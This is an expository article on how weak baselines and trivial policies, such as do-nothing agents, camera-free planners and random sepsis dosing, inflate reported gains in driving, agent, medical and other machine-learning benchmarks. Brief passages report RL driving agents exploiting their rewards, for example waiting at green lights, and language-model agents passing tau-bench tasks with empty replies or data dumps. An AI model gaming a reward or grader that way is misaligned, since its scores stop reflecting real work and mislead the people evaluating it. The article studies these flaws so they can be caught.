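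Published papers also leave out comparisons that the learned method lost. McGreivy and Hakim drew a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method widely known to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 12% reported the speed comparison, and 8% reported it in the abstract. By contrast, 80% of the 76 articles with a win to report put it in the abstract. Counting published wins would therefore overstate the success of learning even if every baseline were strong.

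In medicine, the weak baseline often lacks information about the individual. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviews studies that predict a person's mood or stress from sensor data, such as a phone's location. About 77% of the studies compared their model only with a baseline that predicts everyone is always in the population's most common state. A better baseline predicts that each person is always in their own usual state. It needs no sensor data, and for some mood measures it explains over 80% of the variation in the population.

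DeMasi and colleagues then trained models on two public datasets, with 15 and 31 usable participants. None of their six best models was significantly better than the personal guess. On one dataset, the personal guess had an error rate of 29.2% in predicting whether a student was stressed, and the model had an error rate of 29.1%. With so few participants, the test could have missed a small benefit. The models did clearly beat the population guess, so they would have looked successful if that weaker baseline had been the only comparison.

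Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, shows a similar pattern. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 algorithms from leading conferences and managed 7 with reasonable effort. Simple heuristics, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat 6 of those 7. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), a larger study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches. Some of these methods were linear models fitted to data, so the result is stronger evidence for simple methods than for hand-written rules.

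None of these shares is an estimate for driving or robotics, where the baselines and tasks differ. Kunapuli and colleagues checked earlier quadrotor papers, which are closer to the subject, and found one-sided tuning in all four comparisons, but that is a very small sample. Even if it were random, the true share could be a little under half.

Such counts don't necessarily show bad faith. The half-joking list in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) includes skipping the simple baseline and comparing one's own tuned model with rivals on default settings, but a researcher can do either of these without meaning to. McGreivy and Hakim attribute many inefficient baselines to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods and to a shortage of good benchmarks from numerical analysts. They say even experienced specialists find it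 hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. They attribute unequal accuracy more to researchers' freedom to choose what to report, combined with a preference for positive results.

Missing expertise could plausibly explain weak baselines for controllers too. Someone who specializes in training networks may never have tuned a geometric controller, and a control engineer training a network for the first time may produce a weak learned baseline. The cause doesn't change the size of the error in the published gain, but it does affect the remedy. Preregistering an experiment limits selective reporting, while fixing a baseline that is weak for lack of expertise requires someone who knows how to tune it.

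### Scripted drivers that judge automated cars

Regulators also use scripts as baselines, and a weak script lowers the standard a car has to meet. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving for part of a motorway trip. They must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a skilled and attentive driver. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated car should avoid it too.

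The regulation describes two such drivers, both of which can only brake. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested them on cut-ins, where a slower car moves into the lane from the side. The "competent and careful" driver model does nothing until the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake. It brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

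These delays are the same however sharply the other car swerves. If a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it is just reaching the lane marking when the model can first brake. If it drifts at 1 metre per second, it is already 0.68 metres into the model's lane by then.

The regulation's other driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It computes one score for driving that is not defensive enough and another for an imminent crash, each between 0 and 1. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² while the crash score is zero, and at up to 6 m/s² once that score rises above zero. Mattas and colleagues, who designed the model, found in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that anticipation greatly reduces the number of scenarios that count as unpreventable.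 Using this model as the reference therefore holds an automated car to a higher standard.

Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a human driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's reaction, kept the car at constant speed from that moment, and let each model take over in simulation.

| Result | Competent and careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
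|---|---|---|
| Typical braking time compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Events in which it braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The competent and careful model did not brake in the four events missing from its column, and none of those events led to a crash. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model sometimes braked with little reason. In five events it reacted more than two seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

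The timing differences are statistically reliable, but the crash counts are not. A car that never reacted would have crashed in only 24 of the 38 events, so the comparison is 3 crashes in 24 for the supposedly careful driver against 0 in 24 for the humans. The humans' perfect record also results from selecting near-crashes, which by definition are events in which nobody crashed. Still, it is fair to object that a supposedly careful driver crashed where ordinary drivers, about two thirds of them under 35, did not.

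The choice of reference model changes how safe a car appears. An automated system that crashed in 2 of the 24 events would have a safety gain of 33% over the competent and careful model, which crashes in three. If both of the system's crashes were among those three, they would count as unpreventable. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, both would count as preventable. Olleja and colleagues warn that a reference model that is too slow may let an unsafe car pass, while one that is too cautious may require cars to avoid crashes that no careful human could, or encourage early braking that surprises the drivers behind.

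Waymo uses a more elaborate script called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober and always watching the danger, which no human manages all the time. Its reaction time depends on the situation. The underlying idea, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes, is that a driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up. Waymo marks when the surprising event starts and when the evidence is complete, and calls the time between them the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to human driving data then gives the reaction time:

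$$t_{response} = a + b \cdot t_{ramp\text{-}up}$$

When another car swerves abruptly, the ramp-up is short, so NIEON reacts quickly, whereas the regulation's competent and careful model has a fixed delay. NIEON also brakes harder, reaching 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds, and it can steer. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, but a human has to choose without knowing how each would end.

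Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON and Waymo's driving software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 cases the Waymo car had to make an emergency manoeuvre because of someone else's mistake. It avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and by 84% with NIEON. The safety-gain formula converts these results into a gain over each reference driver:

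| Waymo's gain measured against | Collisions | Serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers in the original crashes | 75% | 93% |
| NIEON | 33% | about 56% |

The original drivers are a very weak baseline, because the study includes only fatal crashes, and police reported that many of the people involved were impaired. NIEON is a much stronger baseline, but the tested system's lead over it, 4 collisions to 6, is too small to establish a difference.

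NIEON also starts each emergency at the speed the Waymo car had chosen. This is a fair test of emergency reactions by the equal-speed standard, but it gives NIEON the benefit of Waymo's cautious approach. An attentive human who drove faster would probably have avoided fewer of the crashes. The 33% is therefore weak evidence of how Waymo's software compares with a good human driver over a whole trip.

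On public roads, the usual baseline is the average across all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, over more than 220 million miles. That gain would still be large against a much stronger baseline. If an attentive, sober driver had half the average rate of such crashes, the gain would be 88%. If that driver avoided 84% of them, the same percentage by which NIEON reduced injury risk in the reconstructions, the gain would be about 62%.

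Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready for driverless operation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, in which the software has to match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries, separately for each type of conflict. Waymo can make the test stricter or easier by changing *a*, the constant in the reaction-time formula, and it uses a smaller value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

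Small changes in the reference driver's assumed reaction time can change the result. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts 0.2 seconds later travels another 2.8 metres before braking. If the quicker driver stops just short of a pedestrian, the slower one hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. A company that chooses its own reference driver can therefore make its software look better by assuming a slower reaction, so readers need to know the reaction time as well as the result.

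Kusano and colleagues also use NIEON to check whether their scenarios can distinguish good drivers from bad ones. They run it with several reaction times and test whether its failure rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, the scenarios are too easy or too hard, and Waymo adds more. This check doesn't depend on how Waymo's software performs, and it makes real differences easier to detect with a limited number of runs. But the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so a gain measured on them does not predict how much crashes will fall on the road.

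## Policies that do nothing or ignore what they see

Kusano and colleagues tested whether their scenarios could separate good drivers from bad ones by slowing down a competent driver model. An easier check is to run a *trivial policy*, one that plainly lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it scores well, the benchmark doesn't require that ability, so a learned agent's good score isn't evidence that the agent has it.

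| Trivial policy | Example | What the test fails to require if the policy scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A power-grid operator that never switches a line | Acting at all |
| Repeat one action | A car that holds its speed and heading | Choosing between actions |
| Act by the clock | A robot whose legs follow a fixed rhythm | Observing anything |
| Use only one's own motion | A driving planner without cameras | Seeing the surroundings |

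A policy that does nothing or repeats an action takes only a line or two of code, but one that acts based on the time or its own speed can be a trained neural network that receives few of the usual inputs.

### Planning a path without cameras

nuScenes is a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and it became the most common test for networks that plan a car's path from camera images. The test is open loop. It measures how far the planned path lies from the one the human driver took over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path overlaps another road user.

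Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network that used no camera images. Its 21 inputs were the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD had fewer collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, but that is a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

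The command revealed part of the answer because it was derived from where the human driver went next. But VAD also received the command, and without it the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to the past positions as well, because they came from a human driver rather than the planner under test. They trained a similar network without the past positions, scored all the planners with the same code, and also measured how often a planned path hits a curb.

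| Planner | Error (m) | Collisions | Curb hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own-motion network, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The network without cameras does about as well as both camera-based planners on the two standard metrics and falls behind them only on the curb count. Without data on the car's own motion, VAD has a larger error than the rule that drives straight ahead. When Li and colleagues gave the full VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres.

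The main cause is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. A planner can therefore get a low error by relying on its own speed, and training does little to make it use the images.

Later tests made this shortcut less useful, partly by closing the loop. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) gave a network only the car's current motion and tested it on nuPlan. It scored 69 out of 100 in the open-loop test, compared with 38 for the scripted IDM. In closed loop with reacting traffic, it scored 51 and IDM scored 77.

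Camera-based planners are difficult to test in closed loop because the simulator has to render a new image whenever the car leaves the recorded path. *NAVSIM* (2024) avoids this by showing the planner one real moment and then simulating its planned path for four seconds. In the designers' first test, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. The designers then removed every scene in which this car scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed car scored 22% and the humans 95%.

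The fall to 22% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter removed exactly the scenes that this policy could solve. A trivial policy that the filter did not target is more informative. *ResAD* (2025) lists results for NAVSIM's second version in which an own-motion network scores 64.0 and three planners with sensors score between 76.7 and 83.1. The network leaves the drivable area in 22% of scenes, compared with 2.5% to 10% for the other three. Sensors now make a clear difference, although the network without them still gets more than three quarters of the best score in that group.

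The second version also has a stage that partly restores the closed loop. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), this stage tests the planner on synthetic follow-up scenes and gives the most weight to those closest to where its first plan ended. The benchmark multiplies the two stages' scores, so a planner that does badly in the follow-up scenes loses points even if its first plan scored well.

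### Winning battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the agents have to learn to fight as a team. *SMACv2* (2022) reports an experiment in which each agent could see only its own identity number and the current time step, so it did not know where the enemy was or whether its teammates were still alive. At least one of two RL algorithms still learned a good policy on all but four of the maps.

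Agents can win battles in SMAC without seeing the enemy because SMAC has very little randomness. If a battle always starts the same way and each action always has the same effect, a fixed list of moves that wins once will win every time. RL can find such a list by trial and error. The agents don't need to see the enemy at step 20 if it is in the same place at that step in every battle.

SMACv2, the successor to SMAC, varies the starting positions and unit types between battles, so no single list of moves works in all of them. A fixed script could also succeed in a braking test. If a pedestrian always steps out after four seconds, a car that brakes after four seconds will pass without detecting anyone.

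### Agents that do nothing or refuse everything

*τ-bench* (2024) tests language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling software functions, as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change the company's database. Some requests break this policy, and the agent should refuse them. For example, it should not change a basic economy flight. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one.

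When the right response is to change nothing, an agent that never does anything leaves the database correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that gives only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. It passed 6% of the retail tasks. Another agent, which put all the data it could find into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. This can work when the grader only searches the reply for the right answer.

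Several stronger models also scored below the empty replies, which pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on these tasks. GPT-5 may still have been more useful than the empty replies. Its 15 passes could all be among the 31 tasks that empty replies fail, which would mean it did a good deal of real work, or they could all be tasks that required no work. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27, so at least 8 of its passes were tasks that empty replies fail. Separate pass rates for the two groups of tasks would show how many of each model's passes required work.

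The newer τ²-bench checks more than the original, counting a run as successful only if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer what the task requires (*Divergent Paths*, 2026). An empty reply therefore fails every task that requires a message, but it could still pass one that requires neither a message nor a database change. The original benchmark is still in use, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes its success rule as matching the database.

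Other benchmarks have the same problem as τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven, success at a task did not match the ability the task was meant to test. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. In their checklist, they advise designers to choose correct end states that an agent cannot reach through trivial changes, and to look for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks.

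This problem is worse in a test that counts only harm, because an agent that refuses every request causes no harm and gets a perfect score. By the formula in the previous section, its safety gain is 100% over any baseline that ever does harm. Li and colleagues accidentally produced a driving example when they set VAD's speed input to zero. VAD then planned to stay almost still, and its curb hits fell from 2.47% to 1.23%, a safety gain of 50%. But its collisions rose from 0.33% to 7.98%, probably because the recorded traffic kept moving and ran into it.

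The usual remedy is to score usefulness along with harm. For a chatbot, designers can add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and count each needless refusal as a failure. The overall score then depends on how they combine the success rates on the two kinds of request. An agent that refuses everything gets 100% of the harmful requests right and 0% of the harmless ones, so it scores 50% if the designers average the two rates and 0% if they multiply them. An agent that gets 80% of each kind right scores 80% by the average and 64% by the product.

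Driving benchmarks differ in the same way. HUGSIM, the photorealistic simulator in which Look tested textbook planners, multiplies the share of the route completed by a safety and comfort score, so a parked car gets nothing. NAVSIM's score has the same form as nuPlan's and the same weights for progress, time to collision and comfort, but no speed-limit term and no gate for making too little progress. A car that is already stationary and stays there loses only the progress term, so it can score

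$$\frac{5 \cdot 0 + 5 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1}{12} \approx 0.58$$

in a scene where it should have driven on. That is high enough to make a parked car worth including as a baseline.

### Random doses for sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have trained many RL agents on hospital records to choose the doses. They can't try an untested agent on patients, so they estimate from the records how patients would have fared under it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines this method, *off-policy evaluation*, as computing the value of one policy from data that another policy produced.

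Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, checked these estimates with trivial policies. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, which makes 25 possible actions. Five of the ten policies ignored the patient completely:

- no drugs
- the maximum dose of both
- either no drugs or the maximum, with equal chance
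- any of the 25 actions, with equal chance
- a random action, drawn as often as doctors chose it overall

Of the ten policies Luo and colleagues tested, four were RL agents and one was a network that imitated the doctors. They scored all ten with nine metrics, three reward designs, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

On the full test set, with a reward that penalises signs of deterioration and death, the doctors' own treatment scored −4.39. Scores closer to zero are better.

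| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, averaged over 100 resamples | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at doctors' frequencies | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
| Random, equal chances | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Never any drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| DQN (RL) | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
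| IQL (RL) | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

On the first metric, a policy that picks doses at random, in the doctors' usual proportions, ranks first of the ten. When scores are averaged over resamples of the same patients, it drops to fifth and DQN ranks first. DQN also ranks first on the third metric, but a policy that gives every patient the maximum dose ranks second, and one that gives no drugs scores far better than the doctors' actual treatment. On agreement with the doctors' actual choices, IQL ranks first and DQN ranks last of the five learned policies.

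Weighted importance sampling can go this wrong because of how it uses the records. It gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i R_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

R_i is the total reward for patient i. For each dose a_t that the patient received in state s_t, π is the probability that the new policy would have chosen it and μ is the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy would choose a dose 50% of the time and doctors choose it 2% of the time, the ratio π/μ is 25. A patient who received two such doses has a weight of 625, while a patient who received two doses that the policy and the doctors are equally likely to choose has a weight of 1. The records cover up to three days, so a weight can be the product of as many as 18 ratios,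 and a few unusually treated patients can determine the result.

The doctors' probabilities are themselves estimates from a trained model, and Luo and colleagues found that this model tends to be least accurate when the probability is small, which is where errors matter most. The unusually treated patients are also not a random sample. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture. The doubly robust method adds a second model, which predicts future reward, and is supposed to be accurate if either model is. Luo and colleagues conclude that errors in both models affected it here.

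The RL agents generally beat the random policies when the reward was based only on survival. In one group of patients who recovered quickly, CQL, another RL agent, beat the imitation network on nearly every metric. Luo and colleagues used a single dataset and very simple models with one linear layer, so their results are little evidence of how good a better RL agent could be. But a researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could pick a different winner from the same ten policies.

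Some later work has adopted the check. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a policy that picks doses uniformly at random. A simulator allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare the estimate with what happens when the agent treats simulated patients. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) made this comparison with a diabetes simulator. Training on records grouped into fixed time intervals, a common practice, made the agents perform significantly worse in live use, and standard off-policy metrics could miss the drop.

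### What a trivial policy cannot show

A trivial policy's high score is evidence of a flaw in the test, but it doesn't show that every agent tested is bad. Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy" and expect planners that perceive their surroundings to drive much more safely. In Dauner and colleagues' results, for example, PlanCNN, a learned planner that receives a map and information about other cars, scored 64 in nuPlan's open-loop test, while a network given only its own car's motion scored 69. In closed loop with reacting traffic, PlanCNN scored 72 and the other network 51.

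The same caution applies when a script wins. On nuScenes, the best of Look's textbook planners had an error of 0.43 metres, against 0.65 for UniAD's learned planner. The own-motion network beat both, at 0.35 metres, so the error on this test is poor evidence that either planner drives better than the other.

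## Driving planners that are given a perfect view of the road

Closed-loop driving tests often leave out perception. The simulator gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position, heading and speed of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and the planner only has to decide how to drive. On the nuPlan benchmark, scripted and learned planners get the same information, so neither can lose points for failing to detect something. Scripted planners led by a wide margin in 2023. By 2026 the best learned planners and hybrids had overtaken them on the standard test, though only by one or two points out of 100.

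### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most scripted planners on nuPlan build on IDM, which the traffic researchers Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. IDM controls only the car's speed. A search through the map first picks a sequence of lanes along the route, the car follows the middle of those lanes, and IDM sets its acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

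Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. An engineer chooses the target speed v_0, the acceleration limit a, the comfortable braking rate b, the minimum gap s_0, the time headway T (how many seconds behind the other car to stay) and the exponent δ.

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration. The speed term reduces it as the car approaches its target speed, and the gap term reduces it as the actual gap s shrinks towards the desired gap s*.

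Suppose a car with a target speed of 15 m/s is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. The following car has an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², a minimum gap of 2 metres, a headway of 1.5 seconds and an exponent of 4. The speed term is (10/15)^4, or about 0.20. The desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 metres, so the gap term is (17/20)², or about 0.72. The acceleration is then 1 − 0.20 − 0.72, or about +0.08 m/s². The car closes in slightly and settles about 19 metres behind.

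If the car is instead closing at 5 m/s, the last part of s* adds 20.4 metres, which raises the desired gap to 37.4 metres and the gap term to 3.5. The car then brakes at about 2.7 m/s², well above the "comfortable" rate.

IDM's score depends heavily on its settings. When Dauner and colleagues cut the acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², IDM's closed-loop score in traffic that reacts to the planner fell from 77 to 54. PlanCNN, the best learned planner they tested, scored 72, which is below IDM's score at the higher limit but 18 points above its score at the lower one.

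### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

While calibrating IDM, Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed worked everywhere. The car either drove too aggressively or made too little progress. Their planner PDM-Closed, short for Predictive Driver Model, therefore tries several speeds and picks one at every time step:

1. It predicts where other road users will be over the next eight seconds by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
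2. It runs IDM at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit, each time along the middle of the lane and along lines one metre to either side. This produces 15 candidate paths, each four seconds long.
3. It simulates how the car would follow each path, using the same steering controller and vehicle model as nuPlan.
4. It scores each simulated path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own.
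5. It follows the path with the highest score, unless it expects that path to end in a collision within two seconds. In that case it makes an emergency stop.

According to Le Large and colleagues, the emergency stop works only below 5 m/s and brakes at just 4.05 m/s², which is within nuPlan's comfort limits.

No single part of PDM-Closed accounts for its whole improvement over IDM. PDM-Closed scores 92 when other cars react to it. It scores 89 without the sideways offsets, 88 without the range of speeds and 86 without the prediction of other road users, so the weakest of these versions is still 9 points above IDM.

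PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and it draws its candidate lines only once, at the start of each run. If a parked lorry blocks all three lines, the planner cannot get past.

### The 2023 results on Val14

Dauner and colleagues also defined Val14, which became the standard nuPlan test. It contains 1,118 fifteen-second scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian.

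| Planner | Closed loop, reacting cars | Closed loop, replayed cars | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM (scripted) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (scripted) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The open-loop and closed-loop rankings are almost opposites. PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs are the lane's centerline and the car's own motion, has the best open-loop score of any planner and one of the worst closed-loop scores.

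One reason is that the open-loop score rewards a planner for predicting what the human driver did. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored low in open loop and high in closed loop. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but within half a second of simulated driving it began extrapolating its own small errors, and it eventually left the road.

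Adding information about the past can widen the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores. Dauner and colleagues had a network whose input included only the car's current motion. When they added the previous two seconds, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score among reacting cars fell from 51 to 38. A human's recent motion in the recordings is a good clue to what comes next, but in a closed loop the recent motion is the network's own and includes its mistakes.

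The two tests also score different parts of the plan. The open-loop score covers eight seconds, while nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan before the next one replaces it. PDM-Hybrid therefore keeps the first two seconds from PDM-Closed and lets a network correct the rest, which doubles the open-loop score without changing the driving. When the network could also correct the first two seconds, the driving score with reacting cars fell from 92 to 58.

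An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The ranking averaged all three scores, so the network helped it win without improving how the car drove.

These results were a fair warning to researchers who had compared learned planners only with each other. But the comparison was biased towards the scripts, because the networks had learned to copy human paths, while PDM-Closed chose its paths with a formula close to the one used to score it. In earlier quadrotor papers, the same asymmetry favoured the learned agents.

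### CaRL and the value of a simple reward

Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch by training a network on the results of its own driving. Earlier RL planners for CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, earned reward for matching a speed, position and heading that a hand-written planner had calculated, so the hand-written planner's mistakes became part of the goal. A network called Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned the full reward for speed.

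Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used a simpler reward:

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for minor faults such as speeding. If a car completes 0.2% of the route in a step while driving 4 km/h over the limit, its speeding factor is 0.5 and it earns 0.1 points. A collision ends the run, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, which is up to 50 points if it crashes halfway. T deducts only one more point.

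The simple reward gives the network less guidance at each step, so the network needs more data. The networks learned from batches of simulated driving. With batches of 256 time steps, Roach's reward led to a CARLA score of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With batches of 1,024, the simple reward led to a score of 38, while the car trained with Roach's reward could barely drive and scored 2. Large batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. Extending training from 10 million to 300 million time steps then raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. The longer training took a week on a machine with eight graphics cards.

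| Test | CaRL | Scripted planner |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed cars | 91.3 | 92.8 (PDM-Closed) |
| Val14, reacting cars | 90.6 | 92.1 (PDM-Closed) |
| CARLA | 64 | 73 (PDM-Lite) |

The CARLA test has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged dangers. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other faults. PDM-Lite, a scripted planner written for CARLA, finished every route, while CaRL completed 82% on average and hit other vehicles twice as often. CaRL also drove 31% faster, at 16.4 km/h against 12.5. Without safety-performance curves, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in collisions comes from speed. In some of CaRL's collisions, another car ran a red light and hit it from behind, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault.

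On nuPlan, CaRL's reward did not match the weights in the official score. Jaeger and colleagues trained another version with those weights and twice as much data, a billion time steps. It scored 93.9 among replayed cars and 93.1 among reacting ones. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed, which is also designed to optimize the official score, on both tests, and its lead was about a point.

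CaRL's lead came from better progress, a more comfortable ride and never leaving the road, not from fewer collisions. When the other cars reacted to the planner, the at-fault collision score averaged 97.1 for the tuned CaRL and 97.9 for PDM-Closed. Over 1,118 scenarios, CaRL lost the equivalent of about nine more scenarios to collisions than PDM-Closed did. By the safety-gain formula, switching from PDM-Closed to CaRL gives a gain of about −39%, although chance could easily explain a difference this small.

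### Learning from copies of itself

GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner from 2025, took the same approach much further. It learned through *self-play*, in which copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulation. It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days and used no recordings of human drivers. It never trained on nuPlan's data, but Le Large and colleagues list its Val14 score among reacting cars as 93.8.

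GIGAFLOW's network takes its reward weights as input, so one network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Someone still has to choose those weights before a test, so the learned planner has a few adjustable numbers, much like a script. Jaeger and colleagues point out that their tuned CaRL scored within a point of GIGAFLOW with a thousandth of the training samples. Total compute was similar because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster.

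*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes networks that used GIGAFLOW's ideas to learn to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They fell short of GIGAFLOW's results on CARLA and on Waymax, another driving simulator. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play network that scored only 67 on Val14. On a separate set of highly interactive scenes, their self-play networks almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves, but their collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close that gap. Distelzweig and colleagues think GIGAFLOW avoids the problem by varying the reward weights during training, which exposes the network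 to many driving styles.

### Hybrids and the current leaders

Hybrids now have the best scores on Val14. The last column below shows scores on interPlan, which has 80 harder scenarios made by adding obstacles such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan recordings.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed cars | Val14, reacting cars | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54 |
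| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | Learned | 93.9 | 93.1 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | – | 92.4 | 74 |
| RAD | Scripted | – | 92.3 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Scripted | 92.8 | 92.1 | 42 |
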